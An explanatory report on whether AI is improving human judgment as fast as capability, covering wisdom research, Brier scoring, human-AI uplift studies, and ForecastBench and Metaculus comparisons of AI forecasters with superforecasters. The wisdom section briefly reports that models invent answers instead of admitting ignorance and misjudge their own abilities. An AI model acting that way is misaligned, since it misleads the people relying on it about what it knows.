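# Is AI improving human judgment as fast as it improves capability?

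## What does it mean for AI to improve judgment?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have advanced quickly at mathematics, programming and other work whose answers a person or a computer can check. Many important decisions are harder to check. A government that licenses a new technology, or a doctor who chooses between two risky treatments, has to act before the facts are known and may never learn how the other choice would have turned out. Judgment is the ability to choose well when the facts are uncertain and feedback is slow, absent or disputed.

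It matters whether judgment is improving as fast as capability because powerful AI systems create hard decisions, such as how far to trust them and what to let them do. People may face those decisions before their judgment has improved at all.

### Capability, AI judgment and assisted judgment

The phrase "AI improves judgment" conflates several quantities that can grow at different rates. Capability is what an AI system can do across tasks, and researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with checkable answers. AI judgment is the quality of the system's own forecasts, recommendations and evaluations of arguments. Assisted judgment is the quality of forecasts or decisions a person or group makes with AI help.

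Suppose a mayor must decide tonight whether to evacuate a riverside district. An AI system that writes a flawless flood simulation in a minute has shown capability. If the system puts the probability of a flood at 30%, its AI judgment depends on whether that estimate is sensible and whether it gives sound advice about what to do at 30%, when a false alarm would make the next evacuation harder. Assisted judgment depends on what the mayor then decides. The mayor gains nothing from good advice if they ignore it, and may do worse than with no system if they follow bad advice.

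These quantities are linked, since a better simulation will often yield a better probability, but the link can be weak. For example, in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. That summer the research group Active Site recruited 153 novices for eight weeks of molecular biology tasks in a laboratory and randomly assigned them to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. The models seemed to help at individual steps but had no significant effect on success across the three core tasks together, according to an account by one of the trial's researchers published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial measured both the models and people's ability to use them, and 40% of participants never uploaded an image, which might have helped them find their mistakes. The result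 is good evidence that a benchmark score cannot replace a measurement of people, but it is weak evidence about judgment today, because laboratory work is mostly skill and the models are now old.

### Wisdom and intractable problems

Psychologists have studied much of what good judgment involves under the name of wisdom. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) applies that research to AI. It defines wisdom by its function, as what people use on intractable problems, which do not yield to analytic techniques such as optimisation. Sometimes the difficulty lies in the goals, because the values at stake share no common scale or because the outcome would change what the chooser wants. It can also lie in the probabilities, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, small initial differences grow into large ones, the underlying process keeps changing, or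 the situation is far outside anyone's experience. Other problems have a best answer, but finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation.

In this account, people use two kinds of strategy for such problems. Object-level strategies produce candidate answers and include heuristics (rules of thumb such as "avoid the worst-case scenario"), causal stories about how a situation will unfold, and formal tools such as risk-scoring algorithms. These strategies can conflict, as when "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" both seem like reasonable advice. People use metacognitive strategies to manage the object-level ones by seeking missing information, deciding which strategy fits the case, and checking whether the result is plausible.

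Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with three invented people. Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, shows intellectual humility by recognising that she does not understand a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history, considers whether the patient's unusual situation makes his expertise less useful, and adopts his view. These steps were not part of her medical knowledge, though she could hardly have taken them without it. Willa, whose children are fighting about money, urges a compromise that protects their relationship, but would question that advice if one child were exploiting the other. Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has already lost and works out what might have caused the loss.

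Johnson and colleagues argue that AI has become smarter but "its wisdom has not kept pace". They point to models that invent an answer rather than admit ignorance, and that misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. They suggest this happens because training typically rewards a model's outputs and not the reasoning behind them, so a model could learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without learning the strategies that produced them. In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, Johnson compares AI to a child genius, whose intelligence would not be enough reason to trust them with the nuclear codes.

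The claim behind this comparison is a hypothesis from an opinion article, and the studies it cites for these failures date from 2024 and 2025, which is a long time ago for AI. A more serious problem is that showing one thing lags another requires measuring both, and there is no established benchmark for wisdom. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests of AI metacognition mostly cover confidence judgments on well-defined tasks. They only sketch a possible fuller test, in which models would reflect on detailed social dilemmas and human raters would score the reflections.

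It is also unclear how separate wisdom and capability are in an AI system. *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (Piran, 2026) proposes a test in which a model advises on a scripted case while the circumstances change. The model should revise its recommendation when an audit reveals a new risk, but not when a user merely becomes more insistent, and it earns no credit for consistency by repeating a bad answer. The paper leaves open the crucial question of whether these scores predict the quality of independent decisions better than capability scores do. That will be hard to establish, partly because there are few independent families of models to compare. In a simplified simulation, a study of twelve families detected a modest real advantage 74% of the time, and a study of eight detected it only about half the time. If wisdom scores add no predictive value, the supposed gap between wisdom and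 capability may just be ordinary capability improving later on tasks that are difficult to grade.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting is the part of judgment that is easiest to grade, because sooner or later the event happens or it does not. The usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions:

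Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, fᵢ is the forecaster's probability for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

Squaring the error makes honesty the best strategy. If a forecaster believes the true probability is p but states f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p. Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a forecaster who hopes to beat the system with unjustified zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they state 70% and 0.30 if they state 100%.

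The leftover term, p(1 − p), depends on the question, not on the forecaster's honesty. It is large for a close election and tiny for a near-certainty. A Brier score of 0.10 is therefore impressive on some sets of questions and poor on others, so an AI system and a person can be compared fairly only if they answer the same questions. The score also barely penalizes errors about rare events. If a disaster has a 1% chance, ruling it out worsens a forecaster's expected score by only 0.0001, yet a mayor's or safety regulator's decision may depend entirely on the difference between 1% and zero.

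Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about 80% happen. This is a virtue, but a limited one. Brier listed ten actual rain forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% on every occasion would have had perfect calibration and a score of 0.21, without being any help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. The real forecaster scored about 0.095, by telling the wet occasions from the dry ones. (Brier's original formula counted rain and no rain separately, so his own figures are twice as large.)

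Even a perfect forecast doesn't settle what to do. A Brier score can measure the accuracy of forecasts like the mayor's 30% once the outcomes of enough similar forecasts are known. But the decision to evacuate at 30% also depends on how the mayor weighs lives against disruption, and Willa's advice to her children includes almost no forecasts to score.

### Uplift and complementarity

Measuring assisted judgment requires an experiment that compares people working with AI help to similar people working without it. The difference in what they achieve is called uplift. The standard design is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI, so that any systematic difference in results comes from the AI and not from who chose to use it.

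The word "uplift" is a little misleading because the effect can be zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call it a misnomer for that reason, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label. Paskov and colleagues also interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies, and the interviews show why uplift is hard to measure. Models can change during a trial, and members of the control group can use a chatbot on their own phones. One researcher complained that people confuse how well users perform with AI now and how well they would perform after a few years of practice. An uplift figure therefore applies only to a particular model, group of users and time.

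Uplift compares the assisted person with the unassisted one. Complementarity is a stricter standard, which requires the person and the AI together to have a smaller error than either has alone (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026, *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*). A result can easily meet the first standard and fail the second. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates this with two tasks from a single experiment, spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds.

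| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Uplift | Gap to the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

AI help raised accuracy in both tasks, and by more on the hotel reviews. But participants would have judged the reviews even more accurately if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

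The hotel pattern is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search for papers and extract data, then combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Their 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found much the same. The pooled studies mix accuracy with speed and creative quality, and the results vary widely, so these averages are a poor guide to any single use. But they suggest that in many settings, AI can improve people's judgment and still leave it worse than the AI's own.

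People working with AI do sometimes outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In an inventory-management experiment, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an average score of 0.534 for people working with a language model, against 0.484 for the better of the person and the model working alone. Such gains may appear and then disappear as AI improves. In the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), they arise only while the AI is strong enough to help but not so strong that bypassing the person works better. That range narrows as the person's knowledge and the AI's overlap more.

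Complementarity is also an incomplete goal. Ferrario and colleagues point out that researchers can establish it only once they know the right answers, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to trust the AI about a particular patient. A weak person and a weak AI can also achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, even if their joint performance is still poor. And uplift may be the more relevant measure where law or ethics rules out leaving the decision to the AI.

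### From a successful trial to a changed decision

A tool can raise assisted judgment in a trial and still change very little because decision-makers do not use it. Forecasting offers a precedent from outside AI. Prediction markets, in which people trade on the outcome of events, and prediction polls, which combine many people's stated probabilities, often predict more accurately than traditional intelligence analysis. Yet when Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed national security professionals for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, US intelligence agencies had not systematically built these methods into their reporting. The paper identifies the main barriers as bureaucratic politics, a lack of knowledge about the methods, and decision-makers' lack of interest in probability estimates, which making the estimates more accurate does not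 fix.

Stronger evidence may not help much either. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 30 US cities that had run 73 randomised trials of changes to their communications with residents. The cities later adopted the change in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which changes they adopted. Adoption depended most on whether the trial had altered a communication the city already used or had required a new one. If AI advice follows the same pattern, a forecast inside a briefing that officials already read is more likely to affect their decisions than a more accurate forecast on a separate platform.

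## Do AI systems forecast as accurately as the best people?

On short-range questions with clear answers, the best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters still beat a team of leading AI systems by a wide margin on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. By the summer of 2026, the professionals' lead in the same contest was too small to distinguish from luck.

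The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The most trustworthy comparisons are live ones, in which people and AI systems forecast events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data or on the web. However, researchers have to wait for the events before they can score the forecasts.

### How ForecastBench works

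The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design, which the institute has since revised. Every two weeks, the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions.

Half of the questions are market questions, which come from platforms where people already bet or forecast, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by the end of September 2025. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates by filling templates with figures from public data on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. One asked whether the Philippines would see more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30 days of the previous year.

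In the original design, AI teams receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline and return a probability for each. A market question needs one forecast, and a dataset question needs up to eight, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. As each date arrives, the benchmark checks the forecasts against the latest data. A new AI system joins the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because rankings based on fewer results are unstable.

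The human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters and gave each 20 questions from a set of 200. The superforecasters worked alone for about half of the nine-day exercise, then saw one another's forecasts and could discuss them. The human score uses the median forecast on each question, taken from an average of eight responses. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096 (lower is better), well ahead of the public's median at 0.121 and the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.122.

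Those three scores are directly comparable because everyone answered the same questions. Later AI systems answered different ones, so the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty:

adjusted score = Brier score − question difficulty

For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose the market price implied a 60% chance of an event, a forecaster gave it 80%, and it happened. The market's Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the forecaster's is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, so the forecaster's adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12. Lower scores are still better, and a forecaster who repeats that day's price always gets zero.

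Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute fits a statistical model that treats every score as the sum of a forecaster part and a question part. If forecasters with good records on other questions all do badly on one, the model treats it as hard. The institute then adds a constant so the results look like ordinary Brier scores, and gives the market and dataset halves equal weight.

This makes it possible to compare people who forecast in 2024 with a system that entered in 2026, but only through a chain of intermediate models, and each step in the chain adds some uncertainty.

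### The gap closes

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report that superforecasters were still more accurate than the best AI model in October 2025. Superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081, against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (lower is better). Superforecasters achieved 68% of the possible improvement over always answering 50%, and GPT-4.5 achieved 60%. The public's median forecast fell from second place to 22nd in a year. On a straight-line projection, the best model would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

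The institute also opened the leaderboard to outside teams, who could use any tools they liked. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported that the gap was 0.017 points by January 2026. Two outside entries, one from Elon Musk's xAI and one from the forecasting company Cassi, tied for second place. Superforecasters were still ahead in April, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* stressed their lead on market questions. By then the institute was reporting scores on a "Brier Index", which is (1 − √score) × 100, so always answering 50% gives 50 and perfect foresight gives 100. On market questions, superforecasters scored 80.3 and the nearest AI system scored 75.8.

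In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported parity in the sense that the difference in accuracy was too small to distinguish statistically. For Cassi's system, the top AI entry, the p-value was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values were lower for two xAI entries (0.16 and 0.15) and one from Google DeepMind (0.14), so a modest real deficit is more plausible for those systems.

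Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the market half of the benchmark, which no named AI entry had done before. On the other half, which uses dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. That is less surprising, since machines are well suited to looking up past figures and computing base rates.

These results don't prove that AI systems and superforecasters are equally accurate. A test with little data can miss real differences, and this one has little data on human forecasters. In *The Copier Line*, an independent reanalysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) found that the superforecasters' score includes only 57 resolved market questions, which together carry as much weight as their 521 dataset questions. The institute itself warned that many confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better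 than AI superiority.

### What the leading systems do

Most of the top systems are one or more language models inside a scaffold, which is software that guides the models' searches and prompts and combines their answers. For example, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system used several subagents, which are separate runs of a model with their own research tasks. It gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A competing system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question. These forecasts are similar, but that does not show that any of them is right.

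Scaffolds can be simple or elaborate. For its January entry, xAI gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question, two search tools and a way to run code, then averaged eight forecasts. Cassi used a longer sequence:

1. A model breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries.
2. The system retrieves current articles and discards those that are irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in the January version) each make a forecast.
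4. Another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability.
5. If that probability is far from the market price on a market question, a model reviews it and may change it.

The last step improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01 points, more than half of its gap with the superforecasters at the time. Cassi has since refined the details but kept the overall structure.

Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of the platform's own studies, compared the five best scaffolded systems in its autumn 2025 tournament with a plain version of their underlying model. The scaffolds added 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus' scale, about as much as nine months of progress in the models. Among the developers Metaculus surveyed, 86% of prize winners combined several forecasts, which lets some errors cancel out. Winners also made about 28 calls to a model per question, compared with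 7 for the others. Many capped their probabilities so that one misread question would not ruin their score for the season. These survey results are correlations, and the practices may not explain the wins, because careful developers may both adopt them and catch more bugs. Time spent on development had almost no correlation with the score.

Metaculus also enters its own simple bots (automated forecasters), which give a model some news and one fixed prompt. In the prompt, Metaculus asks the model to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer. Metaculus also notes there that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. One of these bots won the tournament in early 2025. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of them made the top ten.

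### Professionals against bots

Metaculus's tournament series, FutureEval, is a useful check on ForecastBench because professional forecasters make new forecasts on the same questions as the bots in each season that includes a human comparison. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

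Metaculus forms a bot team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer, because choosing them by their results on the shared questions would reward luck. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and on numerical questions it is the average of their probability distributions. The head-to-head score compares how much probability the two teams gave to what happened. A score of zero means they did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

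| Season | Bot team's score | Uncertainty | Clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 95% interval −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 95% interval −18.8 to 1 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 95% interval −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 95% interval −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 95% interval −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 | No |

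Bots showed no sign of catching up during the first four seasons. Then most of the gap disappeared in less than a year. The small improvement from spring to summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784). The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The table has no entry for autumn 2025, when Metaculus ran a bot tournament without this comparison.

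The spring result is stronger evidence of near-equality than a high p-value alone would be, because its interval is narrow. Even the interval's worst end for the bots, −4.87, is only about one-fourth of their deficit in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals scored better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. Bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, although the samples were small.

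Individual professionals still have an edge over individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. By summer only four did, and professionals held six of the top ten places. These rankings add up points over all the questions, so a bot that leaves some unanswered tends to rank lower. In spring, a Preseen bot averaged 23.2 points on the 71 questions it answered, which would have put it fifth if Metaculus had ranked by average. The rankings are also noisier than the team comparison, since some competitor is likely to get lucky each season.

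The teams probably tie, even though the best individual forecasters are human, because averaging helps the bots more. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. This may be because different bots make different mistakes, while ten strong professionals already agree on most questions. Weak bots lower a team's score, though, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

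### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and bots forecast on about fifty topical questions per season. In spring 2026, people finished first and second, and Preseen's bot came third. Metaculus' own simple bot came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, but most of them barely took part. It also came 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

Bots did better still in the summer season. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot called laertes was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with Preseen, had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville has since changed that view, and attributes the improvement more to the amount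 of research an AI can do than to better intuition. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board.

Luck has a large effect on rankings in a season of fifty questions. One of Preseen's bots did well in spring but had fallen to about 40th partway through the summer. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

Some developers offer trading profits as evidence instead. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believes him, but points out that an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mistaken prices, while a person might need hours to find one. Profits therefore reflect speed as well as accuracy. In July, Alexander guessed that bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else.

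### Is the human baseline too old?

Good Judgment is the most persistent critic of the claim that AI systems forecast as accurately as the best people. The company sells forecasts by human superforecasters to governments, charities and businesses, according to its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It has an obvious interest in the answer, as do the companies that sell AI forecasts, but its objections deserve a reply.

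Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with a human score from July 2024. It argues that the superforecasters in that exercise worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The claim that they worked largely alone is overstated, since Karger and colleagues included a group stage, but the point about updating is fair. The institute also concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

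FutureEval provides the best reply, because it collects new forecasts from professionals instead of relying on ones from 2024. In July, Good Judgment itself praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmarks fresh, and noted that the professionals had won every contest "by a large margin", which was true of the results then available. But in September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result, and the professionals' lead was no longer large, even though they can now use AI themselves (a later section covers how much that helps). However, Metaculus also combines its professionals' forecasts by taking a median, so neither test rules out that a team of superforecasters who argue and update for weeks would still beat the bots.

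A new superforecaster round would settle part of the dispute. The institute promised one for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), written in late November after conversations with people at the institute, still relied on the July report for its claim that AI equals or beats top people on traditional forecasting questions. Good Judgment has said that another one-off exercise would only "reset the clock", and that it would prefer a continuing contest with updates and questions from real decision-makers.

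In a survey by the institute, superforecasters raised a related worry that, with new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. This is a good reason to distrust a single top-ranked system, but it applies less to FutureEval, where Metaculus selects the bot team using separate questions.

### Is it fair to compare a crowd with one system?

The opposite objection is that ForecastBench may be unfair to AI. A group's median forecast is usually more accurate than a typical member's, so comparing one model with the median of several superforecasters gives the people an advantage. A reader made this point in a comment on a forum copy of *How well can large language models predict the future* and asked how the best model would compare with the best individual.

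This was a reasonable complaint about the plain models of 2025, which each gave a single forecast. It applies less to the systems that reached parity, since xAI averaged eight forecasts in its January entry and Cassi combines several models. FutureEval also compares teams with teams and individuals with individuals, as the reader wanted. If the human advantage came only from averaging, bots should do relatively better in the individual rankings, but they do worse.

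### Does ForecastBench reward copying the market?

GPT-4.5 earned the best AI score on ForecastBench's market questions, but Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that it had mostly repeated the market prices ForecastBench gives competitors, which date from ten days before the deadline. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Market prices are usually accurate, so GPT-4.5 could score well by repeating them without showing much ability to forecast. This matters because market questions are supposed to be the better test of judgment, since many concern one-off events for which there is no table of past figures.

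Simple models forecast much better when they are given the price. The institute runs its own models on the same questions with and without it, and gives them no search tools. According to Dominus, they typically score 68.1 on the Brier Index with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. Even with the price, they score below the 70.93 they would get by submitting it unchanged.

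Could copying explain the July result too? Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price, and 442 were significantly worse. None was significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, beating the market by 0.022 and 0.017 Brier points. Each result would be statistically significant on its own (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017).

Dominus argues that it is fair to consider only these two because other people had singled out both before this analysis. That is convincing for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out for having the best market score, so its selection may partly reflect luck.

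Still, copying the market price alone would not have produced Cassi's score. In early April, a forecaster who submitted the market price from the day of the deadline would have scored 76.3, slightly more than the best AI system's 75.8. In August, the same strategy would have scored 72.3, while Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. The superforecasters' score had fallen from 80.3 without any change in their forecasts, because the index shifts with the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, so differences at one date are more informative than the trend. Some AI systems therefore seem to have moved from roughly matching the market to improving on it.

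We don't yet know how well AI systems would forecast without market prices to improve on. Cassi's system uses the price directly in its last step. The superforecasters also saw prices, and some of their written explanations mention them, so the contest was even in that respect. But a government that wants a forecast about an obscure border dispute will often have no market to consult.

A test by the Financial Times suggests that this dependence is real. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for instance, they gave a rate cut a 100%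 chance when the market was in the low 90s. Interest-rate decisions are a narrow subject with unusually good markets, so the AI could copy more from the market and had less to add than it would on most questions.

### Can backtests be trusted?

Claims that AI had matched the best forecasters began well before July 2026, and most relied on backtests. In a backtest, researchers ask a model about events that have already happened and try to hide the outcomes from it. This gives results in days instead of months, but the answers can leak. A model may have learned them from training data newer than its stated cutoff date, or a search tool may return an article updated after the event. Telling a model to ignore outcomes it already knows does not work well.

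Metaculus reviewed several of these claims and found none conclusive. In one, a model scored 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, better than the human crowd's 0.0952. It did so only after its developers recalibrated its probabilities, which they did not do for the crowd, and the result did not hold up on other questions. A more careful study reported a score of 0.108 for a system called the AIA Forecaster and 0.111 for superforecasters. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. They also tested it live against market prices, but said that 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

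The July report and the FutureEval results avoid this problem because nobody knew the outcomes when the forecasts were due. Backtests are still useful to developers who want to compare two versions of a system quickly. The Financial Times test was also a backtest, although the newspaper took precautions against leaks.

### Are these the right questions?

Good Judgment's remaining objection is to the kind of questions in the benchmarks. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment says these are really dataset questions, since sports and climate records provide much of the answer. It says its clients bring problems with little data and no precedent.

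FutureEval partly answers this, since Metaculus staff write questions on subjects from geopolitics to law. But every question in its spring season had an answer within about five months, and a benchmark can only score questions phrased precisely enough to settle. The evidence for parity therefore covers forecasts of whether specific events will happen soon. Decision-makers often need other kinds of forecast, such as conditional forecasts of what will happen if they choose one policy over another. People at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander they think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts.

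## Can AI predict the effects of a decision, or the progress of AI?

A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a district needs to know how likely a flood is, and how likely people are to die with and without an evacuation. A system that predicts floods well may still be poor at estimating the effect of an evacuation, because accurate predictions can rely on patterns that stop holding once someone intervenes.

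AI systems have predicted the results of many randomised trials fairly well, but nobody has shown that they match top forecasters on the effects of one-off decisions. Forecasts of AI progress have a worse record, and most of the errors have been underestimates.

### Ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts

Suppose a storm is due next week and is equally likely to leave the river high or normal. The mayor usually evacuates the town when the river is high and rarely when it is normal. Evacuating halves the risk that someone dies at either river level.

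| River | Probability | Chance the mayor evacuates | Risk of a death with evacuation | Risk of a death without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Normal | 50% | 20% | 5% | 10% |

An ordinary forecast gives the overall probability of a death, which is 22.5%.

A conditional forecast estimates the probability of a death given that the mayor evacuates, P(death | evacuation). The river is high in 80% of evacuations, so the risk is (0.8 × 30%) + (0.2 × 5%) = 25%. When the mayor doesn't evacuate, the river is high only 20% of the time, so the risk is (0.2 × 60%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 20%. Evacuations therefore seem to make deaths more likely.

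A causal forecast gives the probability of a death if the mayor orders an evacuation whatever the river level, written P(death | do(evacuation)). The order doesn't affect the river, so each level still has a 50% chance. The risk of a death is (0.5 × 30%) + (0.5 × 5%) = 17.5% with an evacuation and 35% without one.

The river level is a confounder, meaning it affects both the decision and the outcome. The conditional forecasts of 25% and 20% are perfectly accurate and would score well on a benchmark, but a mayor who treated the difference between them as the effect of evacuating would make the wrong choice.

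Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that an AI system could build a causal forecast by combining many conditional ones. For example, it would compare evacuating with staying at each river level separately. Ten yes-or-no confounders produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but manageable for an AI. The method works only if the AI includes the confounders that matter.

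Companies already sell such forecasts. In its guide *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, FutureSearch tells customers to use one tool for events outside their control and a separate causal tool for their own choices. According to Alexander, at least one company tries something like the many-branches method, but there are no studies of how well it works.

### Tests of conditional forecasts

The original version of ForecastBench came close to testing conditional forecasts. Karger and colleagues asked models for the probability of each combination of two events (both, only the first, only the second, or neither). Dividing the probability of both events by the total probability of the second gives a conditional forecast, the probability of the first event given the second. But the superforecasters never forecast these combinations. The researchers calculated the human figures as if the two events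 were independent, which put the humans at a disadvantage.

About a year ago, the institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Alexander gives no figures but says the models didn't seem to fully understand the concept. The researchers expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump once models grasp the idea. They would not guess whether today's systems are better or worse at conditional forecasts than an average smart person. They are preparing a new benchmarking experiment, with results due in a few months.

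### Replaying a game with one thing changed

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a real mayor had chosen differently, but in a computer game, researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on. In 2017, the US intelligence research agency IARPA proposed testing forecasters this way, using games of *Civilization*, in which players build rival empires.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, applied the idea to AI with Freeciv, a free clone of *Civilization*:

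1. Five computer-controlled civilizations play until turn 60, and the researchers save the game.
2. A model reads a report on each civilization's cities, technologies, treasury and history, then answers questions such as whether one of them will have more than 25 cities on turn 240.
3. The researchers copy the saved game and change one thing. In one pilot they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury.
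4. They play the altered game forward and score the model's forecasts against the result.

All nine models in the pilots forecast the altered games better when they knew about the change. The average gains were small, from 0.013 to 0.062 points. Lee and colleagues call the pilots demonstrations, not a full test.

In a larger study that followed in November, also titled *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed each saved game 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happens in 300 of the replays, its true probability is about 30%, and a forecast of 40% has an error of (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01. Scoring forecasts against these probabilities removes most of the luck from the score.

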